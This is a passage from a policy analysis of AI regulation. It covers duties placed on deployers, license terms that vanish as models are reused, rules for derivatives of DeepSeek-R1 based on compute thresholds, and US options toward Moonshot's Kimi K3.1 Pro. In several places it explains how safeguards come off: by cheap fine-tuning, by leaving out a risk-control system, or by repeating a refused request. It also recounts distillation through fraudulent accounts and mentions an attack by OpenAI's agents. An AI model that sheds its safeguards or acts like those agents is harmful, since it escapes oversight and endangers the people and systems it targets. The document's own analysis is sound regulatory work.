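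Foreign companies can use the same system. *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, by AppInChina, explains how to build a product around a filed Chinese model so that the product probably needs only registration. AppInChina helps foreign developers sell in China. By November 9, 2026, Apple Intelligence had completed filing for use on tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple apparently had to update its filing to cover new devices, which fits a system that approves services.

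### Three ways to bind a deployer

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer introduced earlier, sells a cloud company access to its model. The cloud company resells that access to the accounting firm, which uses it to run an assistant for clients. The government wants the firm to stop anyone from using the assistant for hacking. It could place a duty on the firm, require Alder to pass on a condition by contract, or decide who may use the model at all.

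| Method | Who checks | Who faces punishment | When a cloud company resells access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct duty on the deployer | A government office | The deployer | The accounting firm still owes the duty, and the cloud company may have duties too |
| Condition passed on by contract | The supplier | The state can punish the supplier, which can cut off or sue its customer | The condition reaches the accounting firm only if the cloud company's contract repeats it |
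| List of permitted users | The supplier, against a list the government approves | Whoever gives access to someone not on the list | The cloud company can't resell to the accounting firm unless the list includes it |

China mainly imposes direct duties, sometimes on both companies. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) explains that under China's 2023 rules on synthetic text, voices and images, the company that offers a service and the company that supplies the technology must both file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. If the accounting firm breaks the Interim Measures, officials can warn it, order it to correct the problem, and suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. They can do this without Alder's help, and a longer chain of resellers doesn't weaken the duty.

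Direct duties are hard to enforce because there are so many deployers. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the regulator acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The campaign also dealt with illegal content, so the figure doesn't show how many companies had skipped registration, but it is many times the number of services on the two official lists. Direct duties also work best on public products, which officials can find and try. An assistant that only the accounting firm's staff could open would be much harder to notice.

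A list of permitted users gives the government the most control. The US tried one when it let only named organizations, the trusted partners, use Mythos 5. This is practical for a model that a few dozen organizations need, but a government could hardly approve every accounting firm in the country. A list also doesn't control what users do with the model, so a dishonest employee of a listed organization could still misuse it. Once a developer publishes the weights, the list no longer restricts who can use the model.

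### Contracts as a way to regulate

Most suppliers already set conditions for their customers in usage policies. Anthropic's limits on military use led the Pentagon to ban Claude, which suggests that a supplier may struggle to impose conditions on a customer more powerful than itself. A legal requirement would strengthen the supplier's position, since it could tell every customer that the law requires the conditions.

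China already requires some terms of this kind. Providers must sign an agreement with every registered user, and the 2025 standard requires them to announce when they will suspend someone who keeps entering illegal requests. The 2024 document set the limit at three such requests in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider choose the limit, so a company worried about losing customers can set a high one.

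The main advantage of contracts is speed. Alder can see requests as they arrive and close an account within minutes, while a government office would have to open a case. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Alder has no contract with the accounting firm, and the cloud company may not pass on the firm's name with its requests. If Alder finds a hacking attempt in the cloud company's traffic, it can complain to the cloud company or cut off its access, which would also cut off hundreds of innocent customers. The government can solve part of this problem by requiring the cloud company to identify its customers and enforce the same conditions on them.

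### License terms after a model changes hands

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't cut off a user by closing an account. It can attach conditions to the license, as licenses written specifically for AI models do, including Meta's Llama Community License and the OpenRAIL family. These conditions may prohibit uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making, but the developer depends on everyone who reuses the model to notice and follow them.

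In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often license labels carry over when datasets and models are reused. They started with Hugging Face, where developers list the datasets used to train their models. They then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for applications that load those models, and confirmed each use by analyzing the code. They found 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They sorted the licenses into categories, including permissive licenses, which allow almost any use, and licenses written for AI.

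In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one item had no declared license. Jewitt and colleagues found that in the other 87,639 chains, when the model had an AI-specific license, the application kept that kind of license only 4.2 percent of the time and usually had a permissive label instead. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a license that restricts its use, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a license declared a different kind.

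Licenses that require anyone who shares a modified program to share its source code survived the same step much more often, 39 percent of the time. For decades, programmers have had tools for checking those licenses, but no comparable tool warns them that a Hugging Face model's license bans using it for surveillance.

These results show that the labels disappear, but the obligations can remain. A programmer can put a permissive license on their own code while the model it loads remains under its original terms. An application that lost the label may also never have broken any of the conditions. The harm is that the next user gets no notice of those conditions. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels rather than legal texts, and that they could include only the 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data. The method also counts a model and an application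 again for each dataset behind the model, so models with many datasets have more influence on the percentages. And it covers public code, so it can't show how carefully a bank's lawyers read a license before the bank uses a model.

Even so, the losses are too large for a government to rely on labels. A related audit suggests that burdensome conditions aren't the main cause. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) studied permissive licenses, which require little more than a copy of the license and a notice naming the copyright holder. Of 2,104 cases in which an application used a model that came with both, the application kept the notice in only 5.75 percent. People who ignore such an easy condition probably haven't studied a list of prohibited uses.

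Better tools would help. In the same audit, 74.2 percent of the permissively licensed applications on GitHub came with complete license documents, compared with 3.2 percent of the models on Hugging Face. The audit attributes this partly to site design, since GitHub's users expect a separate license file while Hugging Face treats the license mostly as a label. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that both sites show the licenses of everything an application builds on and warn about conflicts. A government could require this of a few large sites much more easily than it could inspect thousands of programmers. Warnings would inform honest users, but they wouldn't stop someone who had downloaded a model to misuse it. The paper recommends contracts or controlled access for developers who need their conditions to hold.

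### What a firm license can require of the supplier

A firm license for Alder can't bind the accounting firm directly, but it can make Alder responsible for knowing its customers. Alder might have to verify who they are, ask what they plan to build and watch their requests for signs of misuse. It would also have to suspend customers who broke the rules and report serious cases, much as Chinese providers must do with users who break the law. The license could also forbid Alder from selling through a cloud company that doesn't do the same. The EU's AI Act demands less on this point, requiring suppliers to give information about their models to the companies that build on them.

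The licensing authority could check how seriously Alder took this. An inspector might open an account under a false company name, ask for help attacking a dummy website and time Alder's reaction. Test accounts like those in the Guangzhou guide would serve a similar purpose. Alder would have a strong reason to cooperate, because it would risk its license if it kept a dangerous customer for the money.

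That pressure could also make Alder too cautious. If it can lose its whole business over one bad customer but loses only a little revenue when it cuts off a good one, it will suspend accounts on weak evidence. The accounting firm might lose its assistant during tax season without learning why. The license should therefore require Alder to give reasons and hear appeals, except where a delay would be dangerous. Monitoring also raises a privacy problem, because the requests contain clients' financial records. Alder could have software screen the requests and employees read only the ones it flags.

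Even a careful supplier sees only part of what a deployer does. Alder can read what the accounting firm's assistant sends to its model, but it can't see what the firm's own software does with the answers or what the firm asks another developer's model. A firm that loses its account can move to another supplier. If it can run an open-weight model itself, no supplier will be monitoring it. The authority could let licensed companies warn each other about customers they had banned, though that would make a mistaken ban much more damaging.

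A deployer that connects a model to tools that can move money or attack a network creates a risk that the model's supplier may never see. A government should place a duty on such deployers directly. It could follow China in asking less of a company that uses an already tested model, but the company should still have to test whatever it adds. For ordinary chatbots and writing tools, vetting by the supplier is probably enough, and officials wouldn't have to keep track of every small company that uses AI.

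## DeepSeek-R1 and the models derived from it

A supplier can monitor how customers use a model and cut them off only while it controls the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave up that control over R1, a reasoning model, when it published the weights for anyone to download. It also published six smaller models distilled from R1. Newer models have long since overtaken all seven, but DeepSeek described in unusual detail how it made them, so they are a good test of rules about derived models.

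### R1 and its six distilled models

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek then gave the model math and coding problems and rewarded correct answers. This later training cost about $294,000 in chip rental. On a 2024 math competition for American high school students, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, solved 39.2 percent.

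DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's open Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 sample answers, most of them from an unfinished version of R1. The smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), solved 28.9 percent of the competition problems, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o still did better on graduate-level science questions and on one of two coding tests.

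A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam after DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers. DeepSeek trained another Qwen model of the same size with extensive reinforcement learning instead, which cost more, and that model scored only 47 percent.

DeepSeek left further training of the distilled models to other researchers. Nobody can count all the later versions, because R1's license lets anyone modify the model without telling DeepSeek. Hugging Face lists only the versions that people upload there, and its records often omit what a model was derived from, as the missing license labels suggest.

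Under model approval, officials would have to decide which of these descendants are new models, and they would have a different reason to worry about each kind. R1 took little extra training, but it was so much better at math than V3 that officials could learn little about R1 from V3's approval. The distilled Llama models get their weights from Meta and their reasoning from R1. If someone outside DeepSeek trains a copy of R1 to stop refusing dangerous requests, the copy gains no new abilities but will help with requests that R1 would have refused.

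### Copying a closed model through its answers

Any customer can try to distill a closed model, because distillation requires only the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

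Anthropic's announcement contains no records that outsiders could check, and the company had a political interest in the accusation, which it used to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rivals' models improved. But DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 needed only 800,000 examples, so 13 million suitable ones could plausibly have made a large difference. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on the accusation for Fortune, describes a long debate about when distillation is fraud and when it is standard practice.

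A model trained on Claude's answers contains none of Claude's weights, so a rule about fine-tuning wouldn't treat it as a version of Claude. The developer could present the model as entirely its own work. Officials could find the connection only in the developer's training data or in Anthropic's account records. Anthropic says such models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

Even an honest developer may not know whether its model has learned from another model's output. Guo and colleagues report that V3-Base's training data consisted of web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A law that treated every model trained on another model's output as a derivative would cover almost any model trained on the recent web.

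### Four rules for derivatives

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right under EU rules only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that compute is a proxy for the underlying test, which is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

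The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that anything the original developer later does to its own model counts as part of the same model's life, so R1 would be the same model as V3. This does little harm if the developer's duties continue throughout that life, but in a system of one-time approvals, approving V3 would also approve R1.

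Under the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), anyone whose fine-tuning of a covered model passed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million would have taken on the duties of a developer. The threshold applied only to models the bill already covered, normally those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. For smaller changes, the original developer would have stayed responsible and had to assess in its own tests what modified copies might do.

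Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative left out copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which looks like a drafting mistake. The original developer still had to explain how its tests dealt with any later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

SB 53 counts compute from both the initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 by splitting one long training run into several short ones. This method works less well when different companies carry out the stages. New York's current law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's definition of a frontier model and counts compute in the same way. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute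 to meet the threshold. A company that pushes another company's model over the threshold with a modest amount of extra training would therefore make a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

Only New York's original act dealt with distillation by name. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its parent was one and the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The parent also had to be larger, and the distilled model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". Outsiders would have struggled to check whether the parent was larger, because many developers keep the size of their models secret.

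The law firm Burgher Gray (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, warned that this would burden a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation. However, the act imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so the startup would have been exempt. The exemption would also have let a small company copy a frontier model without taking on any of those duties.

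New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment replacing it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped the distillation rule. A distilled model is now covered in New York only if it exceeds the same threshold of 10^26 operations as any other model, and distillation is attractive mainly because it takes much less computation.

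### The rules applied to one model

Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A hobbyist fine-tunes a copy with 10^22 FLOP, and a second company heavily modifies another copy with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Guo and colleagues assumed that a chip rents for $2 an hour. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the hobbyist spends roughly $14,000 and the second company roughly $42 million.

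Under the EU's rule, the threshold is a third of the original model's 6 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25. The hobbyist is far below it, while the company is above it and becomes the provider of a new model. Neither change would have counted under SB 1047. The company's modification reaches 3 × 10^25, but the fine-tuning threshold doesn't apply because the original model is below 10^26. SB 53 adds the compute for the original and the modification, but the company's total is 9 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. New York's original act doesn't cover either change because, as under SB 1047, the parent isn't a frontier model.

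The results change if the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the company makes the same modification. SB 1047 would then have counted the modified model as a new covered model. But the EU's threshold would rise to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would no longer become a provider.

| Rule | Fine-tune of 10^22 on an original of 6 × 10^25 | Modification of 3 × 10^25 on the same original | Modification of 3 × 10^25 on an original of 2 × 10^26 |
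|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline | Not a new model | New model | Not a new model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Not covered | New covered model |
| SB 53's count | Below the threshold | Below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25 | Frontier model, but the modifier itself used too little compute under New York's version of the definition |
| New York's original act | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier model only if the change is distillation, with duties only for big spenders |

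Under the EU's rule, therefore, the more compute a model's developer used, the more outsiders can change the model without becoming providers. This makes some sense for deciding whose work the model mostly is, but it is the wrong way round for catching dangerous changes, because the same amount of extra training may do more harm on top of a stronger model.

The real R1 family would have fallen almost entirely outside the compute thresholds. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. V3-Base uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, so training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk and a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 53. By the same estimate, distilling R1 into the largest Llama model took 4 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below even the EU's fallback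 threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP.

### Changes too small to count

If a model already contains the information needed to answer dangerous questions, training only has to change when it refuses. Guo and colleagues themselves warn that fine-tuning could compromise the safety protections of a public model. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of examples, with three passes through them, would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, around one five-millionth of the 6 × 10^25 in the example above.

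Some safeguards can be removed without any training. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate compared with other leading models, and as much better with a separate risk control system. Someone who runs the downloaded weights can leave that system out. Doing so uses no training compute, so no training-compute threshold above zero can cover it.

A lower threshold would help less than it seems to. The Commission first considered a threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Crossing it costs about $4,000 at the prices assumed above, so thousands of hobbyists, university groups and small companies could have become providers of general-purpose models, most of them for harmless work such as improving a model's Danish. The threshold would still have missed the removal of safeguards just described, which used less than 1/200 of that compute.

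It would also have divided DeepSeek's own models oddly, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model above the line and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model below it, although the Qwen model scored slightly higher on the math competition and in competitive programming. A high line exempts the hobbyists but misses even more of the changes that matter. No line in between solves the problem, because compute measures how much work went into a change but doesn't show its purpose.

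### Testing the original in its worst form

The best way for an approval authority to deal with derived models is to test the original as a hostile user might alter it, rather than trying to track every copy. Before approving a release, the authority would have the developer remove the model's refusals, train it on relevant specialist material, connect it to tools and measure what it can do. Many developers already have versions without refusals for internal use, so the first step would require little extra work.

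Several texts contain parts of this idea. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined its most dangerous class of models to include those that "could be easily modified" to perform well at dangerous tasks. Bullock and colleagues note that safeguards for end users did not take a model out of that class. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's original act required large developers to describe how they tested whether modifying a model or combining it with other software could increase the risk.

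The authority would have to decide how hard the testers should try. It could set a budget of, say, 1 percent of the original's training compute. For the model in the example, that is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 60 times what the hobbyist used. An approval could then cover every modification up to that size, and anyone who planned a larger one would need a new approval. This threshold would be better justified than any in the four rules because it would match the limit of the testing.

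Worst-case tests can still miss later improvements. An official who tested Alibaba's Qwen model before R1 existed couldn't have trained it on R1's answers, and that training improved Qwen far more than reinforcement learning alone did. Officials should therefore leave a safety margin, and a wider one if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because they can't correct an underestimate after the weights are public.

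Developers of open models may object that they shouldn't have to answer for what strangers do. That is a fair argument against punishing them for every misuse, but a weaker one against testing, because only they can prevent copies from existing.

### Hosts and capabilities

Another response is to regulate the companies that store models or rent out computers. A site such as Hugging Face could take down a copy whose description advertises that it never refuses, and could require uploaders to name the parent model. This would hinder careless or lazy users by making dangerous copies harder to find. It wouldn't stop a determined user, who can share the files privately and run a small model on a home computer.

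SB 1047 would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. These duties suited the company in the example that spends $42 million, but they wouldn't have covered someone removing safeguards with a few rented chips. Lowering the threshold enough to include that person would require cloud companies to investigate a very large number of ordinary customers.

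Judging derivatives by capability would avoid the odd results in the table. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 partly did this, by covering any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Bullock and colleagues explain that the legislature later replaced this test with the $100 million cost condition.

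A capability test suits a distilled or heavily modified model because it can show what the new model can do that officials haven't already examined. But it is hard to find someone to run the test. A hobbyist has neither the expertise nor the permission to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and officials can't test a copy they don't know about. Testing a copy that has only lost its safeguards adds nothing, since it has the same abilities as the original. Officials learn more about such copies by testing the original without its safeguards before release.

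### The decision to publish

When the US government objected to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut the model down within hours. Nobody could have done that with R1, because people had already downloaded its weights. A government can fine the developer, ban the model or order the developer to delete its own copy, but the other copies will keep working. SB 1047's shutdown requirement reflected this limit by applying only to copies that the developer controlled.

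A firm license does no better once the weights are released. The hobbyist spends too little to need one. Revoking the developer's license doesn't bring back the weights, and the threat of revocation has no effect on a developer that has closed down or moved abroad. The license can require the developer to publish warnings and help investigators, which is useful but won't make the copies safer.

A firm license can do more before publication. It can require a named executive to approve the release after seeing the worst-case tests, and forbid the company from publishing under commercial pressure while tests are still running. It can also require a trial period in which customers use the model through the company's own servers, so that the company sees real attempts at misuse while it can still fix or withdraw the model. Model approval could impose the same trial period on each release, but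 a license also covers weights that leave the company through theft or a careless upload.

The argument for waiting is that a company can still publish weights after holding them back for six months, but can't take them back once they are published. But delay also postpones the benefits of release. Guo and colleagues released the distilled models partly so that people without large computers could use them, and outside researchers need a model's weights to study how it reasons. Delay also achieves little if another developer has already published a model that is as capable and as easy to alter. Officials should therefore consider what a release adds to the models already available, and be strictest with the first open model to reach a dangerous ability.

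Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully prevent copying either, because rivals can distill the model through its answers. Licensing the developer has a clearer advantage over approving the model in dealing with distillation. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The pattern was visible only across many accounts and more than one model, so a condition on any single model's approval would be poorly suited to catching it. A license could require the developer to look for such patterns in all its traffic and warn other developers. This would slow distillation but not end it, since a copier can spread its requests over more accounts and a longer time.

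## Kimi K3.1 Pro: a frontier model from abroad

A government can require tests or a trial period before release only if it has authority over the developer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, one of the three that Anthropic accused of copying Claude, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model. Moonshot made it by giving its earlier Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, a great deal of further training. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

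At first Moonshot only sold access to the model, through its apps and an API. It charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that by November 5 the weights were on Hugging Face for anyone to run. Moonshot's open models can still come with conditions. The license for Kimi K3, quoted in a July post by Willison (2026), requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over any 12 months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially.

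Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training data, because it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the published version 81 percent and the old Kimi K3 33.3 percent. Removing the material therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot decided how much to remove, and no American official had the power to demand more.

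### Three months behind, or six

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It takes an open model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out and 93 days before December 3. The 93-day figure grows daily until a better open model appears, so the 64-day figure is a fairer measure of how quickly Moonshot caught up. Both could be too low, since American developers may have reached the same score earlier with unreleased models.

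In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Epoch combines results from hacking tests into a single score (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some scores come from only a few tests, and the estimate doesn't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights hadn't been released yet.

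The two estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January, which is closer to Raschka's figure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on earlier open models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

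The gap limits what a purely domestic rule can achieve. The US government imposed its license requirement on Fable 5 on June 12. Less than five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model with a higher score on Raschka's index. Officials were particularly worried about hacking, where Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models, so that danger may have taken longer to spread. Even so, keeping Fable 5 off the market would have delayed public access to similar capabilities by only months. That delay is useful if defenders use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses in the meantime.

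### A developer out of reach

Suppose Moonshot has no office, staff or assets in the United States, and Congress requires every frontier developer to hold a firm license. Officials would first have to establish that the law covers Moonshot, perhaps by estimating its research budget from abroad. They couldn't inspect its servers or question its employees, and they would have nothing to seize if it refused to pay a fine. They could still deny it a license and block its apps and API, which would matter if Moonshot wants American customers. It might accept some conditions to keep them, but it could also give them up and publish its weights anyway.

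Model approval needs less cooperation. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, has already tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. It concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release but was well behind the best closed American ones. Officials could have started testing Kimi K3.1 Pro even earlier, because Moonshot sold access to it for twelve days before publishing the weights.

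A refusal wouldn't remove any copies. In July, the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, and Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is right about determined individuals but less so about businesses, which mostly obey the law. The model's size also makes enforcement easier. Even at four bits per parameter, its 3 trillion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Most people who want to use Kimi K3.1 Pro will therefore have to rent it from somebody, although they could run a small model distilled from it at home.

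### Where a government can still act

A government could require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative, as the EU's AI Act does for many general-purpose models. Officials could then question that representative. But a developer that doesn't care about the market won't appoint one, and a local representative can't protect a data center in Beijing.

The government could also restrict access to its market. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered in 2025 adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would in effect have blocked Americans from using their technology without a license. The list mainly controls what Americans may send to a company, so it is better suited to keeping chips from Moonshot than to keeping Moonshot's weights out of the United States. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese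 Open-Weight Models* that by October 2026 Commerce had not listed the Chinese open-model developers over distillation.

App stores are an easy place to control access because there are so few of them. A 2024 US law aimed at TikTok forbids them to carry certain apps controlled by a foreign adversary. Its definition is written for apps whose users see one another's content, so it may not cover a chatbot. Even if it did, removing the Kimi app would not restrict the API or the weights.

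Cloud hosts matter more. The White House once considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026). The Commerce Department also circulated a draft rule in the summer of 2025, based on its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared for innovation stopped both plans, but some of those officials have since left. Either plan would have worked without Moonshot's help. An American customer could still send requests to a host abroad, but a bank or hospital would probably hesitate to send its data there.

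A hosting ban would also take useful tools away from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents.

Public procurement is the only area where the US already has a firm rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a section that bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or countries including China. According to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI laws, the Department had 30 days to remove such systems, contractors may not use them in their work for the Department, and the Secretary can grant waivers.

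Two proposals would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would extend a ban to the whole federal government and to software that relies on a banned model. Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defense bill names Moonshot and covers models substantially derived from its models, including by distillation. By mid-October, the Senate's defense bill had passed only in committee, while the full House had passed its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

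Commercial users face no such ban. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes a plan to make companies list on their websites the Chinese models they use. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Disclosure would be least reliable for models like Composer 2, because a company that buys a coding tool may not know which model it is built on. The government had the same difficulty with one of its own websites, which used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

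| Point of control | US rule or proposal | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | The EU has a rule | The developer stays out of the market |
| Market access | Entity List, considered for several Chinese AI companies | Copies already downloaded |
| App stores | 2024 law aimed at TikTok, which may not fit chatbots | Websites, APIs and weights |
| Cloud hosts | Draft order and draft rule, both dropped | Hosts in other countries |
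| Public procurement | Defense Department ban in force, wider bans proposed | Private customers |
| Commercial users | Disclosure plan under discussion | Products that hide the model underneath |

### Would strict rules only move users abroad?

A common argument against licensing is that users who lose an American model will switch to a Chinese one. The five senators who questioned the Fable 5 license requirement had a similar worry. The argument's strength depends on price, capability and hosting.

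Licensing would have to make American models noticeably more expensive to drive customers to foreign ones on price. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but other Chinese models cost much less. AISI found that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was also less capable. Customers who care mainly about price already have a reason to switch, so a license that raised American prices by a few percent would change few of their decisions.

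The delay caused by approval could matter more than its price. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after a closed model of similar general ability. If approval had delayed that closed model by 30 days, it would still have reached the public about a month before Kimi. A six-month delay would have put it about four months behind. This assumes Moonshot would have made the same progress anyway, which may be wrong. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. To the extent that this is true, delaying an American model would also delay its imitators.

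A government can regulate who hosts Kimi. If American cloud companies may run it without restriction while American developers wait for approval, users can easily switch to it. Requiring the same approval before anyone hosts Kimi commercially would stop most businesses from avoiding the rule by switching.

There is good evidence that users will choose Chinese models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, measured by tokens processed. But American developers needed no statutory license at the time, so formal licensing can't explain their popularity. The House committees attribute their adoption to cost, customization and performance close to the frontier, and found that no American open model could compete. Amazon has since released Ergo, which Raschka puts about six months behind the best closed models. OpenRouter's figures also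 exclude companies that buy directly from a developer, and Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

The 18-day license requirement in June is a poor test of the argument. A customer who lost Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 without leaving American suppliers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) described the two months before August 21 as a breakout period for open models. By then Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. That period includes the last days of the shutdown, but Kimi K3 also came out during it, so the two effects are hard to separate.

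The risk also depends on who switches. If Airbnb moves more customer service to Qwen, the US may come to depend on a Chinese supplier. The chairmen of the House committees compare this to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to buy but cost taxpayers billions to remove. But Airbnb's choice doesn't make a cyberattack more likely. A criminal hacker is more dangerous, and will prefer a capable model without safeguards whatever rules American developers face. AISI's testers met little resistance from the open models they tried, and got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. Strict American rules still delay the hacker's access to the strongest abilities until an open model catches up.

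### The same test for imported models

Approval can treat Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude alike by requiring both to pass the same tests before any company offers them to the public. A firm license can't be as even-handed, because it burdens only the companies that regulators can reach. The displacement argument is therefore stronger against licensing developers than against approving models, provided that officials apply approval to imports. The Trump administration's voluntary framework gets this wrong by excluding open models.

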